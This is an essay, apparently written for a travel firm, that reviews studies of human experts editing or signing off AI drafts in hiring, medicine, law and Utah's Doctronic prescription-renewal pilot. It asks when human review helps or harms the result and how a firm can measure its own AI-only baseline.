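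The 19,133 people who dropped out had CV scores averaging only 1.4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those who finished. Aka and colleagues think those who finished were mainly more eager to find a job, since more of them, even among those who failed the interview, reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later. They also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave.

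An employer with 34,493 applicants for one post can lose most of them and still fill it, but a travel firm that loses three quarters of its enquiries will go out of business, however good its remaining proposals are. Completion was much higher in the Boston clinic, where 100 of the 114 patients who began the process finished it, but they had an appointment to prepare for and the researchers paid them. A firm should count the clients who abandon the chat and telephone some of them to ask why, because the person who signs off the proposals will never see those cases.

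A question the AI fails to ask can do just as much harm. If an AI's note omits something the client said, a careful reviewer can find it in the transcript. One of g-AMIE's notes, for example, left out pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But if the client had never mentioned the pain because the AI didn't ask, the transcript would have looked complete, and the reviewer would have had to suspect a gap and go back to the client to find out.

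Reviewers told the researchers that the g-AMIE screen gave them too little freedom to contact the patient, as they could only send the message or request a whole new consultation. A third button that sends the client a single question would be an easy improvement. A designer who wonders whether the grandmother can use a bath or needs a walk-in shower could then ask, instead of guessing or starting again.

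A structured interview can also discourage people from volunteering information. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. The researchers count this as an advantage of the AI, because applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer. But those questions are valuable in a service that tries to please the client. For example, a mother who asks how far the hotel is from a hospital tells the firm something about the trip that her answers may leave out.

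Finally, the interviewer can change the client's story before the expert hears it. AMIE's patients had already read a list of possible diagnoses when they arrived at the clinic. Their clinicians found them better prepared, but the supervising physicians worried that patients or doctors would rely on the list too much or settle on one of its ideas too early. A chatbot that suggests Tuscany in its second message may likewise lead a family that would have preferred the coast to settle on Tuscany, and the designer who later reads the chat will see a family asking for Tuscany.

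## Experiments comparing AI work with and without human editing

Most trials of AI in professional work compare experts who use it with experts who don't. These trials show whether AI helps experts, but a firm whose AI already writes the drafts needs to know whether expert editing improves them. Answering that requires an AI-only baseline, the quality of the AI's drafts when no human changes them. Suppose travel designers produce 60 good itineraries in every 100 without AI and 75 with it. If the AI alone would have produced 65, the designers improved its work, but if it would have produced 85, they made it worse.

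Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 451 experiments in which people worked with generative AI, only 54 of which also tested the AI by itself. Across all 451, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile. In the 54 with an AI-only baseline, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher. Picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards biases that comparison slightly against the combination, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

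### Better models, same grades

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and gave each either one of 13 AI models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if graders with over five years' experience in the field scored it at least 5 out of 7. For the self-contained tasks, such as interpreting test results or writing an analytical report, Merali also collected answers from 11 models working alone.

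| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with AI, all models together | 4.34 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |

People using AI scored about 4.35 on average, whether they had an early model or one of the best. This was higher than weak models scored alone, but lower than strong models did. Merali concludes that people can improve work slightly better than their own, but bring much better work down towards their own level.

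The score for the strongest models is the least certain figure in the table. Merali puts it above 6 in one passage and between 5 and 6 in another. The line fitted through all 11 models reaches only 5.0 for a model trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, and 5.5 for one trained with ten times as many. Each model had only about ten of the 109 answers, so one or two very high-scoring answers could noticeably raise its average. Even a true average of 5 would be higher than what people achieved with the same models.

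### Did people spoil good drafts?

The flat result for people with AI comes from 167 pieces of work. For each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, the grade of people's work changed by between −0.33 and +0.27 points (95% confidence interval), while the models' own answers improved by 0.51. Better models may therefore have helped people a little. But if the two trends were really the same, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 70, so people probably failed to pass on much of the models' improvement.

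Merali's participants were not reviewers, so the result doesn't show that they edited good drafts badly. They were given a task and could ask a chatbot for as much or as little help as they liked. On average they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. Someone who asked a strong model for help with one paragraph never saw the full answer that would have scored 6, so they could not have made it worse by editing it. Merali did not investigate why the grades stayed level, and poor use of the chatbot could explain as much of the gap as poor editing.

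The result is more puzzling given the pay, because a participant with a strong model could probably have earned the full $30 within minutes by submitting its answer unchanged. Perhaps many did not realise how good the answer was, or felt they should do the work themselves. Merali also withheld payment for work graded 0 or 1, grades typically given to work that ignored the instructions or showed signs of bot use, so anyone who knew this had a reason to rewrite the AI's text.

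The participants were experienced, but few firms would choose them to sign off other people's work. Merali recruited most of them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and rejected about 90% of applicants. Nearly half of those who remained had at least five years' experience, yet without AI they averaged only half marks. If editing moves work towards the editor's own level, an expert who would score 6 unaided should harm a strong draft much less and might improve it. The experiment had too few such experts, if any, to show this.

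Translators did benefit from better models. In an earlier experiment with 300 professionals and 1,800 tasks, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. That would be about 0.3 points on the later seven-point scale, just above the range that the later data allow. One possible reason is that translators can check each sentence against the original, whereas a consultant reading a strategy memo has no original to check it against. A travel designer can likewise check a train time against a timetable, but has no such source for judging whether the family will enjoy Siena.

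HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in May 2025, comes closer to ordinary review because doctors worked from the AI's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, the newest models' answers were better than the doctors' own, and the doctors could no longer improve them. This supports half of Merali's reading, since editing improved the weaker drafts but merely stopped improving the stronger ones.

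The AI model GPT-4.1 marked the HealthBench answers and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. The marks depend partly on completeness. As in the g-AMIE trial, a doctor could therefore lose points for sensibly shortening an answer.

### Recruiters who overruled a good AI

Earlier researchers worried mainly that people would trust AI too much. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. He had built the applications from an international survey that included a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates were good at it. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others saw AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate the recommendations were.

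The experiment became known for showing that recruiters relax when the AI is good. Recruiters without AI took about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI took about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent no extra time. The group with the weaker AI also did slightly better on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

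Simple accuracy gives a different picture.

| AI's recommendations | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Right about 85% of the time | about 85% | 74.4% |
| Always right | 100% | 84.8% |

The one-point difference between the two groups with imperfect AI could easily be chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the ten-point gap between the better AI and the recruiters who used it is far more important. He argues that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention. He also doubts that the accuracy result would hold up if someone repeated the experiment, partly because Dell'Acqua described the two AIs with different words as well as different percentages.

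Dell'Acqua's figures allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters corrected or wrongly overturned the AI that was 85% accurate. They disagreed with it on about 26 of every 100 applications, and their final accuracy was about 10.6 percentage points lower than the AI's. This implies that they corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 right answers, for a catch rate of about 52% and a harmful-edit rate of about 22%. At those rates, by the break-even formula, recruiters would help only if the AI were wrong more than about 29% of the time.

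The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters corrected nearly all of its mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so both estimates are rough. But the recruiters with the better AI would clearly have scored higher if they had followed every recommendation.

### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

People sometimes do better work without an AI draft. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then the best model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026, reports the experiment. The frontier is the uneven line between tasks that AI does well and tasks that look equally hard to people but that AI does badly.

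About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, from first ideas to a press release. This task suited GPT-4, which raised their average grade from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10, or to 5.9 for those who also received a short guide to using it. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands could grow most. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with both GPT-4 and the guide.

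The researchers did not report how GPT-4 scored alone, so the experiment cannot show exactly what the consultants added. However, the researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would go wrong without a lot of guidance. If it nearly always did, then most consultants corrected it, and someone who counted only those corrections would have called the review a success. Yet more consultants would have reached the right answer if they had never seen the AI's work. A firm therefore needs to know how well its experts do alone as well as how well its AI does, at least for work the experts used to do well without AI.

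Graders who had not been told the right brand also rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a senior partner who glanced at them would have had less reason for suspicion. This is only one task, and newer models may well solve it. But a travel brief can mislead a reviewer in the same way if it looks complete and a crucial detail appears only in the conversation.

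### How the pooled results have changed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large comparison with an AI-only baseline, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments mostly covered older, non-generative systems. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does at sign-off. On average, humans and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

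When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. Both used the same screen layout and an AI with the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
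| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI.

They were more hopeful about creative work, where the combination did slightly better than humans or AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The 2026 update, which covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, still found an overall loss of 0.35, even though generative AI is designed for creative work. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

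The update also found that when people were better than the AI, adding it no longer gave them a large advantage over working alone. The consultants with the misleading spreadsheet are an extreme case of this.

Combinations did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of the job. This is promising, but only three experiments in the older set had divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion from. Agarwal's experiment with yes-or-no questions gives some support, because almost all of its gain came from dividing the questions between people and AI. A travel firm could let software handle prices and connections while the designer chooses hotels in towns she knows, instead of asking her to reconsider the whole itinerary.

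The 2026 analysis should be read with some caution because AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a model from another company, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no errors in the numbers extracted from the 30 papers it checked. The researchers also tested several features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the pattern for divided work is worth testing further but could be a coincidence.

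### Lawyers, and doctors who give the second opinion

In law, AI can now write research reports that score higher than lawyers' own. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025), a *Fortune* article, describes a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Lawyers who could use digital search tools scored 69% for accuracy, authority and appropriateness. ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialist legal products scored between 76% and 78%. Critics complained that the test left out several of the most widely used products.

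The test compared lawyers with AI, but Kahn doesn't report any group of lawyers who edited the AI's reports, so the scores don't show whether lawyers could have improved them. Checking is often easier than writing, particularly when there is a record to check against. A lawyer may take hours to find the right precedent but only a minute to discover that a cited case does not exist. An editor can therefore improve a draft that she could not have written, though she is less likely to improve its argument, which she can check only against her own judgement.

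Kahn reports that at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, AI now writes many of the memos that junior lawyers used to research and write for senior ones, and the juniors verify the citations and edit the text. Chris Kercher, a litigator there, told him that the most senior lawyers often gain most from AI because they can quickly judge whether an argument is sound and would work before a particular judge. This is one lawyer's impression, but it suggests that the firm may have given juniors the checking they are able to do and left judgement to senior lawyers, who have more to contribute.

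The order of work also seems to matter. Kahn describes a study of diagnosis in which doctors who gave a second opinion after seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. This is some of the better evidence for human sign-off on AI drafts, and it counts against using AI as a second reader.

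Kahn also reports an advertising study with a similar result. Beauty product advertisements that AI created alone attracted 19% more clicks in an online trial, while those that people created and AI then edited did worse than those that people created alone. The researchers did not test AI advertisements with human edits, the arrangement closest to a hybrid workflow.

None of these tests involves a client the expert already knows. For a firm that gives personal advice, bankers' edits to AI investment advice are a more relevant case than research memos or advertisements.

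### Knowledge that is not in the file

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI had the same information. Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw a short application and had never met the candidate, and Merali's consultants read the same task description as the model. This design is reasonable because graders need a task with a clear answer. But it excludes the main reason for putting a travel designer at the end of the process, which is that she knows things the AI doesn't, such as the six steps in Florence.

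Dell'Acqua notes that human effort matters more when workers have private information that a machine lacks or cannot use as well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on how people and AI should share scientific work, recommends asking which side has relevant information that the other lacks, as well as which is more competent. A financial adviser may remember that a client sold everything in the last market fall, whatever he wrote on the risk questionnaire. A lawyer may know that the client wants to win the dispute without losing the supplier. An editor with such knowledge could improve an excellent draft even if she would have written a worse one herself.

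General experience is a less reliable advantage. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters gained more than the others from the AI that was 75% accurate, but less from the one that was always right. These differences could be due to chance, though they fit his view that experienced people are more willing to overrule an AI. Overruling it helps only when they have good reason to. A designer with 20 years of experience may replace a hotel because she knows the manager has left, or because she has never liked the chain, and she may be equally confident either way.

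When a designer uses her private knowledge to correct drafts, the firm can also turn her corrections into rules for later drafts, which makes that knowledge less private. She can then spend her time on things nobody could have written down in advance, such as how unsure a grandmother sounds when she says she can manage stairs.

The edits in the g-AMIE trial suggest that a designer should leave a sound draft alone unless she can give a reason for changing it. None of the experiments in this section tested that rule. But if the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI had been allowed to change its answers only when it lacked a fact or got one wrong, they would have had almost nothing to change and would have been right more often.

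### Measuring the baseline in a firm

A firm can measure its own AI-only baseline without sending unedited proposals to clients. It saves each draft before the designer opens it. Another expert then reads the saved draft and the edited version in random order, without knowing which is which, and says which would serve the client better and why.

If editing improves 20% of the proposals and worsens 10%, the firm would need about 230 pairs of edited and unedited proposals for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy firm could collect those in a few weeks. It should also record what each edit changed, because designers may improve the choice of hotels but worsen the timetable, and an overall average would hide both effects.

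If a dangerous error, such as choosing a restaurant that could kill the boy with the nut allergy, occurs in one draft in 500, it will probably not appear among 230 pairs. Planting such errors in the drafts is a better way to test whether designers catch them.

The comparison can also be unfair to editors who know things the assessor doesn't. If a designer replaces a well-rated hotel with a slightly more expensive one, an assessor who doesn't know the reason may count it as a harmful edit. The firm should therefore ask designers to write a short reason for each important change, and have the assessor judge the edits first without those reasons and then with them. If the second judgement is much more favourable, the designers probably know things that belong in the brief.

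## Records from services that already review AI drafts

Records from a running service cover work done with real clients, interruptions and a queue, so they can show habits that an experiment would hide, such as a physician never opening the AI's draft. But researchers running an experiment choose the cases and know the right answers, whereas nobody has graded the answers in a service's records. If a travel designer swaps one hotel for another, the log shows the change but not whether it made the trip better. The records also cannot show how the same client would have fared with no review, or with a different kind of review.

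Clinics are a good place to look, because their software logs when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it.

### Urgent care at Cedars-Sinai Connect

Cedars-Sinai Connect is an online clinic that uses an AI system from K Health. A patient describes the problem in an app. The AI asks about 25 questions in five minutes, reads the patient's medical record, and ranks the possible diagnoses. It also suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The AI combines statistical models trained on past visits with rules taken from medical guidelines, and is not a chatbot that writes prose.

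*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's suggestions with the treating physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The two agreed on every point in 57% of visits. Four experienced physicians then rated every visit where the two disagreed and a sample of the others. They judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%.

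The ratings had four levels. Treating "optimal" and "reasonable" as acceptable, and "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" as faulty, gives a simpler picture.

| | Physician's decision acceptable | Physician's decision faulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation acceptable | 70.9% of visits | 15.2% |
| AI's recommendation faulty | 8.3% | 5.4% |

The AI's recommendations were faulty in about 14% of visits and the physicians' decisions in about 21%. When the AI was wrong, the physician reached an acceptable decision about 60% of the time, which is high compared with the catch rates in most experiments. But when the AI was right, the physician's decision was faulty about 18% of the time. By the break-even formula, physicians with those two rates would improve on the AI only if it were wrong in more than about 23% of visits.

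Physicians were least likely to make a good decision when the AI's recommendation was potentially harmful. In about eight of those 13 visits, the physician's decision was potentially harmful too. These numbers are very small, and the physician and the AI may have made different mistakes, but they are a reason not to assume that people catch the most dangerous errors first.

Urinary symptoms accounted for a fifth of the visits but about two thirds of the AI's overall lead over physicians in how often it got the better rating. Raters preferred the AI in 40.8% of those visits and the physician in 9.2%. For coughs, colds and other respiratory symptoms, which made up most of the visits, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%.

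### Where the physicians did better

Zeltzer and colleagues also looked at why the ratings differed. They examined the 111 visits in which the AI and the physician disagreed, the raters preferred one of them, and at least one made a mistake. The AI did better in 71 of these visits and the physician in 40.

The physicians' most common mistakes were omitting a test or treating without one (22.8% of the 111 visits); departing from guidelines (16.3%), for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus; and not sending the patient to be seen in person (15.2%). A common example was not ordering a urine culture for a patient with repeated urinary infections. An on-screen reminder could prevent many of these mistakes, whoever makes the final decision.

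The physicians' advantages are harder to put into a reminder. They avoided sending people to an emergency department unnecessarily (8.0%), whereas the AI sent some young, healthy patients with COVID-19 there. They coped better when the patient's account on video differed from the one in the chat (6.2%). They could also see the patient, and sometimes saw something that contradicted the AI's diagnosis, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye (4.4%).

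About three in ten of the physicians' better decisions therefore depended on something that came up after the AI's interview. A travel designer who reads the file but never speaks to the family would miss this kind of information. A ten-minute call before the proposal goes out might reveal more than rereading it, especially if the family has discussed the trip at home since the chat.

### Suggestions below the fold

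The comparison is seriously limited because nobody knows whether the physicians read the AI's suggestions, which they had to scroll down to see. If they rarely did, the study compares two separate opinions and doesn't show what happens when a physician reviews an AI's draft. The 18% in the table would then be the physicians' own mistakes, not harmful edits. If they did read the suggestions, some of their good decisions may have come from the AI, in which case its lead over an unaided physician would be larger than the study measured.

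The reason reviewers don't use an AI suggestion matters less to a firm's clients, because they receive the final decision either way, but the remedy depends on it. A clinic should move good suggestions higher on the screen if its physicians are ignoring them, but it needs to find out why if they are reading and rejecting them.

The study also covered only cases that suited the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues chose kinds of symptoms on which the AI had done well before. The AI also gave no detailed recommendations when it had low confidence about whether the patient needed an emergency department, which happened in 133 of the 639 eligible visits with complete records. The physicians may have been useful in those visits, but there was no AI recommendation to compare theirs with.

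Cedars-Sinai Connect withholds the AI's diagnosis from the physician in doubtful cases, so it cannot mislead her. Unlike in exception review, she still sees every patient. A travel firm could similarly give its designer the family's answers but no itinerary when the software cannot satisfy all the requirements.

The raters are another weakness. They knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the AI's and the physicians' recommendations were in different formats. They read transcripts and could not watch the video, so they may have undervalued decisions based on what the physician saw. K Health paid for the study and its employees did the rating, although researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. The raters often disagreed at first, and 114 of the 199 visits in which the AI and the physician differed needed a third opinion.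 Nobody followed the patients to see who recovered.

The AI's lead is still plausible, since the g-AMIE trial also found that physicians' edits did little to improve diagnoses that were already good. But the 10-point gap is too uncertain to justify removing the physician.

### Drafts that clinicians mostly ignored

Replies to patients' messages are closer to the drafts a travel firm writes. American clinics began testing AI-drafted replies in 2023, inside Epic's patient record software. When a patient writes, the AI prepares a reply, usually within a minute. The clinician then clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

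*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Seven took place in working clinics, all using GPT-4. In three pilots, which together produced more than 38,000 drafts, clinicians started from the draft 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the time. The 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% in a later period, after 17 nurses had joined that pilot. In another of the pilots, nurses were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool, perhaps because they answer more of the routine messages.

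Clinicians who did start from a draft usually changed it. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In the experiment with planted errors, by contrast, physicians often sent faulty replies unedited. One likely reason for the difference is that clinicians in the pilots used the blank-reply button to avoid drafts they disliked, and so reviewed only the ones that looked promising.

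*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of these edits from the University of California San Diego. One patient wrote that their knee had recovered but their elbow hurt. The draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the sentence about the knee, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

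In another example, the draft offered to prescribe a stronger dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician was worried about side effects and that the dose couldn't be split, so she asked the patient's opinion. She kept nearly all the pleasantries, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand. A count of changed words would make this look like a light edit, although she changed the most important part of the message.

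The software also added a line to these replies by default, saying that the named physician had reviewed and edited the text. The line therefore cannot show how carefully anyone read the message.

Physicians' low use of drafts may not carry over to travel. A physician can write a short reply in about a minute, so ignoring the draft takes little extra time. A designer who ignores a drafted two-week itinerary has to spend hours writing her own, which gives her a much stronger reason to keep a mediocre draft.

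### Reading more and writing a little less

The San Diego pilot measured time from the software's logs and covered 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in 2023. Fifty-two of the physicians had volunteered to use the drafts, and the researchers randomly chose which volunteers would get them three weeks before the others.

When AI drafts were available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, which was only about five seconds more per message. Their replies were 17.9% longer, and their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be chance. The researchers had designed the pilot to detect a 20% saving, and the results make a saving that large in writing time unlikely.

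*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) shows the same exchange of writing for reading in another service.

| How the clinician replied | Median time before starting | Median writing time | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started with the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
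| Started with the draft and kept less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

A useful draft saved four seconds in total, a difference that could easily be chance. A bad one seems to have added about 14 seconds, because the clinician read it, opened it and then wrote her own reply. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so the rows may also reflect different kinds of messages. But the pattern suggests that a service could save more time by withholding its worst drafts than by improving its best ones.

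Clinicians often felt better off even when AI drafts did not measurably save time. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, with 162 clinicians, reading and writing times did not change, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch. A firm might reasonably pay for that benefit, but it should not count it as saved hours.

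A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), broadly agrees. It includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports low use in real clinics, a nearly universal need for edits, and inconsistent time savings. The two reviews are not independent, because they share several authors and many of the same pilots. Most of the live pilots tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so they are better evidence of how clinicians behave than of how good a draft can be today.

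### What Dartmouth measured in 146,000 conversations

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger analysis, which appeared in July 2026. Dartmouth researchers studied 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They also had six AI models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, draft replies, and compared the drafts with what clinicians write.

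The drafts often differed from the clinicians' replies by being too long, failing to ask follow-up questions, or including irrelevant or wrong medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

That draft was polite and not obviously false, but it gave an answer where a question was needed. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true could easily miss this. A travel draft that recommends a quiet hotel to a couple who want to "get away from everything" could have the same fault if one of them has just been ill.

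According to the university's article, physicians may also spend longer editing such drafts than writing their own replies. This is an inference, because the researchers measured the difference between texts and have not yet studied editing time. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026), scores drafts by how well their content and themes match a clinician's reply. The score estimates how much a clinician would have to change to reach her usual answer.

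Real reviewers may change far less, since physicians in the planted-error experiment left most of the faults alone. A large gap between a draft and a good reply can therefore mean heavy editing or many uncorrected mistakes. The comparison also treats the clinician's reply as the standard. If a hurried physician leaves out a useful warning that the AI includes, the warning counts against the AI. The researchers found the AI's drafts more empathetic and thorough than what physicians wrote when short of time.

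Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says colleagues tell him that drafts save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians edited less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% could take longer than starting afresh. A firm could test these estimates with its own logs by plotting the time spent on each proposal against the share of the draft that the reviewer kept.

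The researchers also trained models to draft better replies. They made two versions of a basic reply, one with something added, such as a follow-up question, and one with something removed, then trained the model to prefer the fuller version. Dartmouth reports that adapting the AI to individual physicians improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%, though editing was again measured in text rather than minutes. A travel firm with a few hundred saved corrections could give its AI similar examples of what its designers add.

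### Utah's three steps from sign-off to sampling

Having a human sign off on every case is expensive, so some services require it only for a probation period. The best-documented example is a pilot in Utah, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The AI asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. It can then recommend another 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, but it is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

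Utah signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from April 2026, describes three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check a random sample. The phases are, in order, sign-off, full review after the event, and a sampling audit.

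Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, as a check of 10% of cases. The difference matters because a full review would find ten times as many renewals a physician would have stopped.

Utah has since approved other companies under somewhat different conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, sets numerical thresholds for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the rules for Doctronic and for "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI may recommend a new treatment for a narrow problem such as mild acne.

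| Pilot | Review before sending | Condition for moving on | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, about 190 common medicines | One physician, every renewal | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, benchmarks met, and state approval | Review soon after sending, then random sampling |
| Legion Health, psychiatric medicines | One physician, first 250 requests | Over 98% agreement | Review of the next 1,000 after sending, with over 99% agreement, then monthly random sampling |
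| Care pathways, new treatments | Two physicians, every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases | Weekly review after sending, then a monthly audit of at least 10% |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that forces the AI to hand the patient to a human. The care pathway rule sensibly allows some disagreement about ordinary cases but none about dangerous ones. A travel firm could similarly accept some disagreement about hotels but require that the AI never miss an allergy.

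The state also tightened Doctronic's conditions during the pilot. Originally, the company needed 250 prescriptions in total to move on. Most of those could have been for blood pressure, which would have revealed little about antidepressants or asthma. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250. A firm that counts all its trips together would make the same mistake, since 250 successful weekends in Paris are poor evidence about a two-week trip with someone who cannot climb steps.

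### Five months of results

Doctronic's first results, published in May 2026, cover five months in which physicians reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

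A second physician then reviewed those disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure can only raise the AI's score, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved. A fairer check would also send some of those to a second physician, without showing her the first decision.

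Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, but that does not mean the AI was unsafe. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If two careful physicians agree only nine times in ten, reaching 98% agreement depends as much on the reviewers as on the AI. Reviewers might meet the requirement by becoming more consistent or by objecting less often.

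Physicians thought the AI was right to escalate 69% of the cases it handed over. They thought the other 31%, nearly 9% of all requests, were escalated unnecessarily. The state welcomed this caution and saw no urgent need to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a physician had approved every renewal, the absence of incidents shows that the AI and the physician were safe together, but not that the AI would have been safe alone.

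The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The company wants to move to the next phase, and each objection from its physicians delays that move. Utah has responded by starting an independent evaluation, and also audits the main figures in the companies' monthly reports. Seven months after the partnership began, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

### What agreement can prove

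A rule based on agreement is flawed because a physician who approves everything without reading it produces a perfect score. Automation bias therefore makes the AI look ready for less supervision.

Suppose the physicians who review renewals miss two thirds of the faulty ones, as in the experiment with planted errors, and never object to a sound one. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases, the physicians would disagree with it in only about 0.7%. The AI would pass both of Legion's thresholds about five times in six, although its real error rate is twice what the second threshold appears to allow. Planting errors during the first phase would reveal how often the physicians miss them.

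The sample size also limits what the first stage can prove. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 cases, the AI can have at most four disagreements. If physicians disagreed with an AI 3% of the time in the long run, it would still meet that limit by luck about one time in eight. The next 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal the higher disagreement rate, which is a good reason to have a second stage.

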